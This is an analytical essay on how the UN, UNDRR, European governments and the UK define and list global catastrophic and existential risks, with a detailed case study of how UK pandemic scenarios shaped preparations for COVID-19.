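Negotiators added the sentence on armed conflict in August. They also wrote that conflict could "in some cases" lead to effects across several sectors. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is probably the clearest case. The rise in food and energy prices that followed could count, though the war itself would not. Similarly, a worldwide famine caused by a nuclear war would qualify, but the fighting would not.

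Most current wars would have failed the test on reach even without this sentence. Hoffman reports that in 2024, 25 million people needed aid in Sudan, 18.6 million in Myanmar, 18.2 million in Yemen and more than 2 million in Gaza. Together they are less than 1% of humanity. The sentence therefore does less to exclude particular wars than to protect the Security Council's control over them, which the July draft had already promised to respect.

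The secretary-general's role shrank with almost every draft:

| Text | What the secretary-general would do |
|---|---|
| Policy brief, March 2023 | Convene a Platform under a standing authority |
| First draft, January 2024 | Write procedures and convene a Platform, with states' encouragement |
| May 2024 | Convene "emergency platforms" at states' request, and write procedures in consultation with them |
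| July 2024 | Write procedures in consultation with states, including criteria for starting and ending a platform |
| August 2024 | Present procedures for states to consider |

Hoffman thinks the August wording implies that the procedures already existed, but it seems at least as likely that governments wanted the chance to reject them. The August draft also asked the secretary-general to "promote the coordination" of the UN's agencies, whereas the July draft had asked him to coordinate them.

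Leaders adopted the Pact on 22 September 2024. They kept the August definition almost unchanged, but negotiators seem to have dropped the emergency platforms in the final weeks. The Pact instead asks the secretary-general to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to complex global shocks, in consultation with member states. It limits him to his existing authority, which is close to what the critics had argued for.

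Russia objected to the Pact on the day it was adopted and proposed an amendment saying that the UN should not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment.

The Pact opens by warning of "rising catastrophic and existential risks", but leaders did not define either term, and the definition of a complex global shock does not use them. The Pact is a General Assembly resolution, so it does not legally bind member states, and no government has to assess an existential risk, spend money on one or report on what it has done. Leaders agreed to review the whole Pact in 2028.

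The phrase could still help officials who want a budget for extreme risks, because they can now point out that their country's leaders agreed to a text that describes these risks as real and growing. But governments can all agree that existential risks are rising even if each has a different danger in mind.

### Definitions from the disaster specialists

*Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), a thematic study by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), describes an existential risk as the worst case at a global scale. It argues that technology, particularly biotechnology and artificial intelligence, is making such a case more likely.

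The study places existential risk within the scope of the Sendai Framework, a non-binding agreement on disasters that runs from 2015 to 2030. This reading is sensible, but the framework's targets were not designed for such risks. One target is a lower average death rate from disasters in 2020–2030 than in 2005–2015. A country could meet it even if the chance of human extinction doubled, because a disaster that has not happened does not add to the death rate.

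Stauffer and Kirsch-Wood's briefing note followed in September 2023. UNDRR and the International Science Council, which represents scientific bodies around the world, produced it with two research groups that specialise in extreme risks. For the note, Stauffer and colleagues adopted two definitions:

- **Global catastrophic risks** could lead to widespread disaster that governments and companies cannot control even by acting together. They could kill at least 10% of the world's population or alter humanity's future course, but humanity could recover.
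- **Existential risks** could cause human extinction or "the irreversible collapse of society worldwide".

The second definition is broader than the American one, which covers extinction alone.

The two tests for a global catastrophe differ greatly in strictness. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so it would fail the 10% test, but it certainly altered humanity's course.

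UNDRR and the Science Council had also commissioned a literature review by Sundaram and Mani to inform the note, but the review did not appear until May 2025. It found that the field has no settled or universally adopted definitions. Sundaram and Mani write that the Black Death is one of very few events in human history that may have met the 10% threshold. The 1918 influenza pandemic did not meet it, since even the highest estimate puts deaths at 5.4% of the population.

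They also found that researchers in the US and UK contributed to about 65% of the academic papers they counted, and researchers in Africa to about 1%. Neither Africa nor Asia had an institution devoted explicitly to these risks. The UN is therefore borrowing its definitions from a field in which most of its members have had little say. Governments that already suspect that the term "complex global shock" serves rich countries could reasonably raise the same concern about these definitions. The imbalance is likely to affect which dangers researchers study first, but it does not make the definitions wrong, since extinction would be equally bad for everyone.

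Responsibility is also unclear. Sundaram and Mani report that governments and international bodies mostly deal with these risks one hazard at a time, often through weakly enforced treaties. The treaty banning biological weapons, for example, has no system for checking that members comply. Even the better-organised regimes, such as those for disease and nuclear weapons, may not account for disasters as large as these definitions describe.

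### Which hazards could escalate

In 2020 UNDRR and the Science Council published a list of 302 hazards for governments to use in disaster planning. It ranges from floods and pesticides to armed conflict. For the 2023 note, Stauffer and colleagues surveyed experts on which of these could grow into a global or existential catastrophe, and used 254 responses. They then selected the ten hazards on which respondents agreed most:

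| Type | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Geological | Volcanic gases and aerosols |
| Biological | Deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms |
| Technological | Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure failure, risks from internet-connected devices |
| Social | International armed conflict, environmental damage from conflict |

All 26 people who assessed international armed conflict thought it could escalate. For flash floods, 38 respondents thought they could escalate and 39 thought they could not.

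The share of respondents who agree that a hazard is dangerous is a doubtful way to choose the worst hazards. The researchers excluded any hazard with fewer than five responses, so one that all five specialists considered dangerous would rank above one that 35 out of 40 did. This may be how harmful algal blooms reached the top ten while asteroids did not. The note describes blooms as causing dead fish, poisoned shellfish and losses for fish farmers, which are serious problems, but it is very hard to see how they would kill 800 million people.

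The note gives a 1 in 6 chance per century of a volcanic eruption of magnitude 7 or more. This is roughly 25 times the chance of a supereruption in the first US assessment, mainly because magnitude 7 is a lower threshold. Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 is for the chance that a volcano would destroy humanity's long-term potential, which most large eruptions would not do. The 1 in 6 figure therefore doesn't show that he badly underestimated the danger, as an argument cited by Sundaram and Mani claims. Tambora in Indonesia reached magnitude 7 in 1815 and caused famines on several continents, but the world recovered within a few years. A similar eruption today could still be terrible, and the note rightly criticizes the lack of a global fund to prepare for one.

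Sundaram and Mani describe a method for breaking a catastrophe into three parts: a vital system that fails, a way for the harm to spread worldwide, and a failure to prevent or limit it. In an asteroid impact, these might be the food supply, a dust cloud and the lack of any means to deflect the asteroid. A volcano or a nuclear war could also block sunlight and ruin harvests, so a government that stored food would be better prepared for all three. The method resembles the British practice of planning for common consequences, but on a much larger scale.

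Survey respondents also named two dangers missing from the official list, climate change and artificial intelligence. There is a fair case for omitting climate change, because it does its damage through heatwaves, floods and other hazards already on the list. The case for omitting AI is weaker. Some of its effects would appear under other headings, such as cyberattacks, but an AI system that escaped its operators' control would not fit any of them very well. Stauffer and colleagues suggested considering both in the revision of the list then under way. It is unclear whether the revised list includes either.

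### The Global Risk Report

The UN did carry out Guterres's other 2021 proposal with the *UN Global Risk Report* (2024), which draws on a survey of more than 1,100 people from governments, business, universities and civil society in 136 countries. UN staff reviewed over 40 existing risk reports, found more than 100 risks and reduced them to 28. Respondents judged how likely and how severe each risk was, and the UN combined their answers into an importance score.

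| Rank | Risk | Importance | Preparedness of international institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure to act on climate change | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | Large-scale pollution | 36.0 | 4.6 |
| 3 | False and misleading information | 35.4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | Natural hazards | 35.0 | 4.4 |
| 5 | Rising inequality | 34.7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | Large-scale war | 32.6 | 4.3 |
| 12 | New pandemic | 32.1 | 4.2 |
| 16 | Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 | 4.2 |
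| 17 | AI and other frontier technologies | 31.0 | 4.1 |
| 28 | Event in space | 23.4 | 3.6 |

Nuclear weapons were the first danger Guterres called existential, yet weapons of mass destruction are in the bottom half of this ranking, well below inequality. This is largely because problems that are already happening score highly for likelihood. For example, 84% of respondents thought false information was already doing significant harm to a large part of humanity. The ranking is a reasonable guide to what worried people in 2024, but not to which risks could end civilization.

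The UN then identified eleven risks that respondents considered both important and badly prepared for, and called them "global vulnerabilities". They include pandemics, AI and false information, but not war or weapons of mass destruction. Large-scale war missed the list by a tiny margin. It scored slightly higher than "biorisks" on importance and the same on preparedness to one decimal place, but only biorisks made the list. A minister who read only the summary could conclude that the UN considers war a lesser problem, which the survey does not show.

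The preparedness scores measure opinion too. Respondents thought international institutions were best prepared for climate change, the risk they also considered most important. They may have been giving credit for decades of conferences and scientific reports, since they rated institutions higher for identifying that risk (5.5) than for limiting its harm (4.4).

### After the Pact

The clearest result since the summit concerns AI, where Sundaram and Mani had found a significant gap in international governance. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting for governments to discuss AI. Leaders had called for both in the Global Digital Compact, adopted alongside the Pact. The panel assesses evidence but has no power to regulate.

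Progress on complex global shocks has been less visible. No secretary-general has formally declared one under the Pact's definition, and the Pact sets out no procedure for doing so. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to revive the Platform or improvise, as Guterres did in 2022.

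## How the UK's risk assessment shaped its pandemic planning

The COVID-19 pandemic tested the UK's definitions of pandemic risk in 2020, whereas the UN has yet to use its definition of a complex global shock in a real crisis. The UK's public inquiry into the pandemic has since published many of the internal assessments behind the UK definitions. These assessments are probably the best evidence available on whether the way a government defines a danger changes what it prepares for.

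Before 2020, British officials planned for two kinds of outbreak. One was an influenza pandemic, which could kill hundreds of thousands of people. The other was an "emerging infectious disease", a new or newly spreading illness other than influenza, which they expected to kill 1,000 people at most. COVID-19 was a new disease that spread like pandemic influenza. In *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024), the retired judge who chairs the UK's COVID-19 inquiry, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

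### Two diseases, two scenarios

The public figures below come from the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (2015) and the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017). The internal figures come from Hallett's report. In every edition, officials assumed that influenza could affect up to half the population.

| Assessment | Influenza deaths | Emerging disease deaths | Emerging disease cases |
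|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, internal | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2015, public | 20,000–750,000 | About 100 | About 2,000 |
| 2016, internal | 750,000 | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2017, public | 20,000–750,000 | Up to 100 | Several thousand |
| 2019, internal | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

In the UK's 2019 risk assessment, the influenza scenario was 4,100 times as deadly as the emerging disease scenario. By June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19, which was over 1,100 times the toll in the emerging disease scenario and a little more than a quarter of the toll in the influenza scenario.

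The small figure was based on SARS, the coronavirus disease that broke out in Asia in 2002. In the 2014 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published as *Emerging infectious diseases* (2024), officials imagined travellers bringing a similar disease home and infecting their families and some hospital staff. They assumed 2,000 cases and a death rate of up to 10%, which gives up to 200 deaths. This was a harsh scenario for SARS, which infected about 8,000 people worldwide and only one in Britain, but it was far too mild for a virus that spread more easily.

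Officials did consider other diseases, including infections carried by mosquitoes and ticks. They estimated that a food-borne outbreak like Germany's in 2011 might cause 3,000 cases and 40 deaths in the UK. They considered different ways an infection could spread, but always assumed the outbreak would be small.

Officials scored emerging disease at 3 for impact and 3 for likelihood, meaning a chance of between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 over five years. They reasoned that new animal diseases reach people more often than that, but that few then spread from person to person as SARS had. The matching assessment for influenza, *Influenza type disease (pandemic)* (2024), gave it 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. The Inquiry's copy of *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2023) shows that by 2016 officials had raised the likelihood score for emerging disease to 4, but its impact score was still 3.

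Part of the gap between the estimates of 820,000 deaths from influenza and 200 from an emerging disease came from different assumptions about the government's response, so the two figures were not directly comparable. According to Hallett, the 2019 influenza scenario left out anything the government might do to slow the virus, while the emerging disease scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control.

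### Why there was no coronavirus pandemic on the list

A coronavirus pandemic would easily have met the 2019 assessment's minimum likelihood for inclusion, since two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had appeared within ten years of each other. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert on infectious diseases, told the Inquiry that such a pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

The assessment's rule against listing risks with similar effects is a better explanation. The guide to the 2019 method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, required anyone proposing a new risk to show reviewers what it would add. On paper, a coronavirus pandemic has much the same effects as an influenza pandemic, including full hospitals, absent workers and many deaths.

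This rule works well for planning mortuary space but badly for planning how to stop the disease. Britain had antiviral drugs for influenza but none for a new coronavirus. COVID-19 also takes about five days on average to cause symptoms, compared with about two for influenza, which gives contact tracers more time. But many people spread COVID-19 without feeling ill, which was uncommon with SARS, so a plan based on SARS could rely too heavily on spotting sick people.

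The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* warned that choosing one scenario for a group of risks can "mask cumulative risk". In its example, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth may be unlikely, but an outbreak of some exotic animal disease is much more likely.

Suppose ten little-known viruses each have a 0.5% chance of causing a human pandemic in the next five years. An official who looked at each virus separately could dismiss all ten, even though the probability of at least one pandemic is about 4.9% (1 − 0.995^10) if the chances are independent.

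### What the government prepared

The UK had one national strategy for a pandemic, which the Department of Health wrote for influenza in 2011 and never updated. The department thought it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus. It planned to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. Under the strategy, healthy people would mostly carry on as normal.

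The government based its supplies on the same scenario. In 2015 it planned to keep enough antivirals to treat half the population. It also had protective equipment for emergency responders and expected a vaccine four to six months after a pandemic began.

The government had prepared much less for emerging diseases. In its 2015 register, it said it would base its response to any new disease on its plans for SARS and influenza. Hallett asked for the national SARS plan but never received it. She obtained only two interim plans by public health agencies, one for SARS from 2003 and one for MERS from 2014, and was not convinced that a national plan had ever existed.

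England had four specialist centres for dangerous airborne diseases, each with two beds. Public Health England, the agency responsible for disease control, used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases. No part of the UK had a testing and tracing system that it could expand for a pandemic.

The exercises had the same gap, since none in any of the four nations tested a new disease at the scale of a pandemic. Officials therefore never rehearsed mass testing or a lockdown. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, simulated an outbreak of MERS with 50 confirmed cases. Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, involved more than 950 people and began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, so nobody could practise stopping the virus early.

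Some of the influenza work was useful in 2020. Officials had drafted emergency legislation and done some planning for large numbers of deaths. The department's most senior civil servant said that the country as a whole never ran out of protective equipment, though some places did. But ministers abandoned the strategy itself very early in the pandemic.

### What the Inquiry found

Hallett said the health department and the Cabinet Office made a fundamental error by leaving a large non-influenza pandemic out of the assessments. She was right to reject some government witnesses' description of COVID-19 as a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. Officials had been planning for a pandemic that could kill even more people, and they had twice seen coronaviruses jump from animals to humans.

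She also found that officials gave likelihood too much weight. This is a fair criticism of the method in general, but it explains little about COVID-19, where officials mainly underestimated how bad a new disease could be. A coronavirus pandemic was likely enough to qualify, and officials who ignored likelihood altogether could still have chosen a scenario with 200 deaths.

Her criticism that officials neglected prevention is much stronger. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the risk assessment fairly well to handle emergencies but unevenly to prevent them. He repeated this so often that he felt like "a broken record".

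Matt Hancock, health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that this neglect did more harm than the choice of influenza. He had an obvious reason to blame the doctrine he inherited, since he had been in charge of the strategy for eighteen months, but he is probably right. A government that had seriously planned to suppress influenza would have thought about mass testing, isolation and border checks, and much of that would also have worked against a coronavirus. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed, because a country also needs a plan for when prevention fails.

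### Other explanations

The scenarios reflected a scientific consensus across the Western world that influenza was the greatest pandemic threat, a view many experts still hold. The department also based them on advice from its expert committee on dangerous pathogens. But in 2013 that committee had said only that an outbreak like SARS was likely, and that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. Officials treated what the committee could estimate as the worst case.

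What officials asked also contributed to the consensus. The chair of the vaccines committee knew of no request from the department to consider pandemics other than influenza. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the advisory group for new respiratory viruses, said its agendas were so full of tasks from ministers and officials that members had no time to consider the unexpected.

Money was also short. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, said it didn't have the capacity to use multiple pandemic scenarios. Hospitals were full every winter. Tight budgets explain the lack of spare beds and laboratories quite well, but they are a weaker excuse for not writing a second pandemic scenario, which costs very little compared with the £376 billion or more that the government is estimated to have spent because of COVID-19.

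Preparations for leaving the EU without a deal also took staff away from pandemic planning. The board in charge of influenza readiness did not meet for a year from November 2018. But the scenarios and strategy predated the 2016 referendum, and the work that stopped was mostly about influenza. Brexit can therefore explain why officials didn't finish their plans, but not why the plans left out a coronavirus. The no-deal preparations may also have helped a little, since the government hired about 15,000 extra staff and built up its stocks of medicines.

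The most serious alternative explanation is that officials did not act on what they learned. After Exercise Alice, participants wanted a plan to expand testing, a paper on South Korea's experience of MERS, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The department assigned none of the exercise's 12 actions to anyone, and never completed the paper or the comparison. It had also put a separate study of quarantine in East Asia on hold to save staff time.

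Much the same happened after Cygnus. In February 2017 a committee of ministers agreed that officials should consider "more radical measures" to control transmission. Two months later, the new readiness board left these measures out of its work plan. By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete.

Officials had identified much of what was missing without help from the risk assessment, but they did little about it. As early as 2003, an exercise held just after SARS had pointed to contact tracing, quarantine and border checks.

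### Countries that had lived through SARS or MERS

In 2015 a traveller returning from the Middle East started an outbreak of MERS in South Korean hospitals. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. They later added isolation rooms and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan made similar changes after SARS. When COVID-19 arrived, South Korea and Taiwan found and isolated cases early.

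David Heymann, an epidemiologist who advised the Inquiry, put their success down to "good basic epidemiology and outbreak control". Officials in both places believed they could stop a new virus before anyone had a vaccine. The British strategy was based on the opposite assumption. Britain had been much less affected by recent outbreaks, with one case of SARS, three of Ebola and a mild influenza pandemic in 2009. Hallett thinks this gave the government a false sense of security.

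This comparison suggests that experience mattered more than definitions. South Koreans had seen a coronavirus spread through their hospitals, so they knew the danger of another one without consulting a risk register. Many Western governments with different risk assessments also concentrated on influenza, so the British scenarios can't fully explain this mistake.

Experience and definitions are hard to separate because officials choose their scenarios from the disasters they remember. South Korea and Taiwan also differed from Britain in their laws, their use of masks and much else, so their two successes do not prove that planning was the cause.

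### How much the scenarios explain

The 2019 guide contains the best evidence that the scenarios affected planning. In its diagram of how to use the risk matrix, risks of limited or moderate impact need only generic planning. Emerging disease had a "moderate" score of 3 in both 2014 and 2016, so an official who followed the guide would have had little reason to write a separate national plan for it. However, the guide came late, and in the 2019 assessment officials told readers not to let a risk's position on the matrix dictate their decisions.

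Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services and could have assessed pandemics differently, but they copied the UK's approach. Scottish officials essentially replaced the population figures with their own. All three governments ended up with the same gap. This is consistent with the scenarios having shaped planning, but the four governments also shared many scientific advisers.

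Influenza had the highest possible impact score in the UK's risk assessment, but this did not lead officials to finish preparing for it. The report on Exercise Cygnus found that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic. This is evidence against a strong claim about how much the assessment shaped planning.

The scenarios probably strongly affected which pandemic officials planned for, but had much less effect on how well they prepared. If the 2016 assessment had included a coronavirus that could kill 400,000 people, officials would have found it much harder to shelve the quarantine study or leave the actions from Exercise Alice unassigned. They might have rehearsed mass testing before 2020. Or they might have dropped that work in 2018 to prepare for Brexit, as they did their work on influenza. Nobody can say with confidence how many lives a better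 scenario would have saved.

### The government's response

Hallett recommended that the UK's governments assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on a single worst case. She said they should consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to deal with it, take account of the country's capabilities, and study how risks combine and whom they would hurt most.

Officials had already fixed the most obvious problem in 2022 by adopting more general disease scenarios, which allowed a new coronavirus to count as either a contained outbreak or a pandemic.

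In January 2025 the UK government said it had strengthened the assessment by opening it to more outside challenge. By that July, it said, five groups of experts were reviewing risks. Officials were also starting a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering to compare the country's capabilities with a broader range of scenarios. The health department was writing a response plan for respiratory diseases in general, which it would then adapt to other routes of infection. This improves on a plan for influenza alone because it does not depend on guessing the right virus.

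The change to multiple scenarios has been slower. In March 2026 the UK government (2026) responded to the Inquiry's second report, on decisions during the pandemic, and acknowledged "mistakes, failures – and successes", but any change to the scenarios has to wait until 2027. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) covers a set of health risks, so planners are less likely to overlook a type of disease, but it still gives each risk a reasonable worst-case scenario.

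The government also scheduled a national pandemic exercise, PEGASUS, for September to November 2025, nine years after Cygnus. Hallett wanted governments to publish a report within three months of each exercise. The government says reports on its largest exercises may take up to 12 months. That is a long wait, given how much of the work that followed Alice and Cygnus lapsed.

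## Which hazards official lists leave out, and why

The UK's risk register included pandemics before 2020, but most national lists omit other dangers that could kill as many people, or include only mild versions of them.

### What surveys of national lists found

In *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, Boyd and Wilson (2022) reviewed five countries' national risk assessments and found that governments leave out almost all of the largest risks. Norwegian officials did write one sentence saying that a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but did not discuss the global consequences.

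Whether "almost all" is accurate depends on the threshold for a global catastrophe. In the UK's pandemic scenario, about 12.5 in every 1,000 people die. If the rest of the world had the same death rate, about 100 million people would die, ten times the 10 million deaths that scholars commonly use as the threshold. British officials therefore already had a global catastrophe on their list, but they counted only the British deaths.

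Boyd and Wilson argue for adding the missing risks on the basis of expected deaths. If a country of five million people faces a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills everyone, the expected toll is 500 deaths a year, more than floods and storms kill in most years in a country that size. They estimate that several existential risks have a higher expected toll than anything usually found on national lists, even over a single year and counting only people alive today. However, the probability of most of these dangers is an informed guess, and if the true chance in this example were one in a million, the expected toll would be five deaths a year.

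They also ranked six invented risks under different assumptions about the scenario (challenging or worst-case), the time horizon (one year or fifty) and the discount rate, which determines how much less a future death counts than a present one. The ranking changed in seven of eight analyses, so these choices can reorder a list. Because the risks were invented, the result doesn't show how often the choices would reorder a real one.

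*National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, a 2023 report by Kevin Kohler for CSS, a research centre in Zurich, compares how nine European countries and the reinsurer Swiss Re assessed power shortages, nuclear accidents, pandemics, solar storms and volcanic eruptions. The countries face similar dangers but gave noticeably different estimates. Boyd and Wilson cite an example from Switzerland. Officials there put the yearly chance of a very strong solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015, then lowered it to 1 in 1,700 in 2020 because of a new mathematical analysis. On the UK's five-year scale, that revision would lower the likelihood score from 4 to 2.

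The European Commission's *Second update on Preventing and managing disaster risk in Europe* (2025) counts how many governments named each hazard as a key risk in four rounds of reports:

| Hazard | 2015 (34 countries) | 2018 (34) | 2020 (33) | 2023 (37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 30 | 30 | 32 | 32 |
| Human health | 25 | 25 | 28 | 29 |
| Drought | 12 | 15 | 27 | 29 |
| Political and geopolitical risks | No figure | 10 | 19 | 22 |
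| Volcanic eruption | 9 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Risks from space | No figure | No figure | 8 | 8 |

The share of countries listing volcanoes fell from about a third in 2018 to about a seventh in 2023, even though an eruption on the Spanish island of La Palma destroyed more than a thousand homes in 2021. Some countries may have relabelled the hazard rather than dropped it, because in 2023 governments could also report a hazard as improbable but very harmful. The share may also have fallen because the countries that joined the latest round include Moldova and Ukraine, which face little risk from volcanoes.

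None of the survey's 18 categories covers a worldwide food shortage or a loss of imports, so a government worried about either would have to report it under another heading.

### What a count of mentions can show

In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the UN Digital Library, an online archive of UN documents, for mentions of existential risks. Nuclear war accounted for 67 of the 97 mentions (69%). They found few mentions of other existential risks, or of existential risk as a category.

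A count like this shows fairly well which dangers UN authors discuss in existential terms, but it is a poor measure of how much the UN does about each one. UN bodies have worked for decades on smallpox and biological weapons, often in documents that never mention the survival of humanity. The UN also began discussing nuclear weapons much earlier than most other dangers, since the General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, was about atomic energy.

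Even hazards that are mentioned often can be left off a working list. Nuclear war is mentioned most often, but Guterres left it off his 2023 list of possible complex global shocks.

### Solar storms and volcanic ash

In April 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull grounded about 100,000 flights across Europe. Neither volcanic ash nor solar storms were then on the UK's risk register. A minister told the House of Lords in December 2025 that officials added severe space weather to the 2012 edition "in light of lessons from the 2010 Iceland volcanic eruptions" (Parallel Parliament's *Solar Events* (2025)). The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, dates the addition to 2011 in *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026). The dates may differ because officials added it to the classified assessment first.

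Both hazards seem to have been left out because officials wanted a precedent that was recent and close to home. Solar storms had good precedents elsewhere, including one that blacked out Quebec for nine hours in March 1989. But British officials did not list the hazard until two decades later, after an ash cloud prompted them to look for rare natural hazards they had missed.

Work on space weather followed the listing. The Met Office opened a forecasting centre in 2014, and the government published a strategy in 2021. The UK has committed about £300 million to Vigil, a European satellite due for launch in 2031 that should improve warnings of solar eruptions. In the 2025 Spending Review, departments relied heavily on severe space weather to justify five packages of bids, which is good evidence that they find a listed risk useful when asking for money.

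The listing did less for planning. According to the National Audit Office, the 2021 strategy had no target level of resilience and no cost estimates. The energy department coordinated the work without being formally appointed overall lead. It struggled to get senior officials to attend meetings, and when it asked other departments for their plans in 2023 and 2024, few replied. The science department formally took over in December 2025, more than thirteen years after the 2012 edition. So a hazard can get onto the register without a clear owner, but a finished plan may then take a long time.

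The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) covers volcanoes much more narrowly, with a scenario in which an ash cloud severely disrupts flights for up to 15 days. The planned response is ash forecasts and consular help for stranded travellers. Officials mention a far larger eruption, of magnitude 7 or more, only as a variation of this scenario, though they say it could cause "widespread devastation" across the northern hemisphere.

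Boyd and Wilson cite a yearly chance of 1 in 625 for a magnitude 7 eruption outside Europe. That is about 0.8% over five years, enough for a likelihood score of 2. Officials therefore leave out such an eruption because they use a single reasonable worst-case scenario, not because the horizon is short. They also concentrate on Iceland because its ash can reach British airspace, whereas an eruption in Indonesia would affect Britain mainly by raising food prices.

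### Nuclear war between other countries

The UK does list a nuclear war between other states, under the name "nuclear miscalculation". In the 2023 edition, officials described a limited war that caused a famine, partly by damaging the climate, and led to a "dramatic increase" in the cost of staple foods in the UK. The response they set out included radiation monitoring, humanitarian aid and border staff to receive refugees, but no measures to maintain the UK's food supply.

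The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* still includes a limited nuclear war but no longer lists famine, climate effects or food prices among its consequences. The table of key changes since 2023 does not mention this. Officials explained that the table left out minor edits, such as clarifications and corrections of drafting errors, but removing a famine is hard to describe as minor. They may have concluded that a limited war would put too little soot into the upper atmosphere to ruin harvests, a question that still divides climate scientists, but they did not say so. In 2026 the government gave the risk an impact score of 4 out of 5.

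The food problem is easy to leave out mainly because the register is for risks that "may directly affect the UK and its interests", in the UK Government's words. A famine on another continent affects Britain indirectly.

Secrecy makes the omission harder to judge. Officials hold a separate scenario for a nuclear attack on the UK at a higher classification, so outsiders cannot tell what it assumes about food. Murray, in *Government accused of 'suppressing' report warning of catastrophic climate risks*, relays a claim in The Times that the government cut references to food system collapse and nuclear war from a published security assessment of ecosystem damage. If the claim is true, some officials had considered these dangers and others decided not to publish what they wrote. Surveys of public registers, including Boyd and Wilson's, cannot show whether a missing hazard was overlooked or classified.

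### A catastrophe that arrives through trade

Suppose a huge volcanic eruption ruined harvests in the main exporting countries, and their governments banned food exports. Britain imports roughly 40% of its food, so it could face severe shortages without any damage to its own territory.

The UK's 2025 risk register has no entry for a trade shock that disrupts the food supply. It does have entries for the loss of Russian gas supplies to Europe and for disruption to oil trade routes, so officials accept that a trade shock can be a national risk. But its entry on the food supply is about contamination. The National Audit Office's *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) notes that food shortages appear in the register as a result of other catastrophes, such as a national power cut or a pandemic.

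The Chronic Risks Analysis covers reliance on global supply chains. It leaves out a sudden worldwide export ban because that would be an acute event, and the companion document on acute risks leaves it out too.

The need for a department to own each risk probably matters more for a collapse in world trade than for the other omitted hazards. The Met Office can describe and score a solar storm, but a trade collapse would involve farming, shipping, energy and diplomacy. A department that volunteered to assess it would take on problems it had little power to fix.

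Even a department willing to list an extreme hazard might find that its impact scale doesn't go high enough. Boyd and Wilson used the Swiss scoring method in a workshop on how a nuclear winter would affect a country not involved in the war. The top impact categories were "seriously inadequate", although Switzerland's scale allows for larger disasters than most.

### Do definitions lead or follow?

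One explanation for these gaps is that officials neglect some hazards because they do not fit the definitions. The rival explanation is that recent events and institutional interests determine which hazards officials worry about, and that officials adjust the definitions afterwards.

An eruption prompted officials to add space weather to the register, which supports the second explanation. Several changes in the 2026 edition also support it. Officials added an entry on digital failures after the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and revised the one on national power cuts after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. In the European survey, the number of countries naming drought rose from 15 to 27 between 2018 and 2020, a period that included two very dry summers. The European Commission also says that COVID-19 forced governments to rethink their approach to disaster risk. But it had issued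 new reporting guidelines in December 2019, which may explain some of the increase in countries naming drought and geopolitical risks.

Space weather probably received so much money partly because funding it served institutional interests. The European Space Agency awards contracts to countries roughly in proportion to what they pay in, so British spending on Vigil also supports British space companies. The department that now coordinates work on space weather is also responsible for civil space policy.

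A definition can also fail to influence which hazards governments list. According to Kohler, the European Commission recommends that national assessments include any risk, however rare, with a likely impact above 0.6% of national income, and that they ideally look 25 to 35 years ahead. A magnitude 7 eruption could well exceed that threshold in most of Europe, but in 2023 only five governments named volcanoes of any size as a key risk.

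The best evidence that definitions influence which hazards get attention comes from the United States. Like the list of hazards Congress had named, the first federal assessment included supervolcanoes but not solar storms. Recent events cannot explain that choice, because nobody alive has seen a supereruption. Local officials in Britain also copy the national list. The register kept by Staffordshire Prepared (2026), a partnership of emergency planners in one English county, includes a nuclear miscalculation abroad, which the planners probably would not have chosen themselves. However, copying a hazard into a register takes much less effort than writing a plan for it.

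Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised both the fear of nuclear war and the price of grain. Yet three years later, British officials had removed the famine from their nuclear scenario and still had no entry for a loss of food imports. Limiting the list to direct effects on the UK explains these omissions better than recent events do.

Most likely, governments usually add a hazard to a list because of an actual event, and definitions then determine which version of it officials plan for. Britain added volcanoes to its register because of the ash cloud, but the register's method limited the entry to delayed flights.

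Researchers can't fully separate the two explanations without a case where only the rules changed. The UK's move from a two-year to a five-year horizon in 2022 is an imperfect test because it came just after COVID-19 and in the same year as the invasion of Ukraine. The next edition of the register also published much more of the classified assessment than earlier editions had. A hazard that first appeared in that edition may have been added because of the longer horizon, the recent events or the fuller publication.

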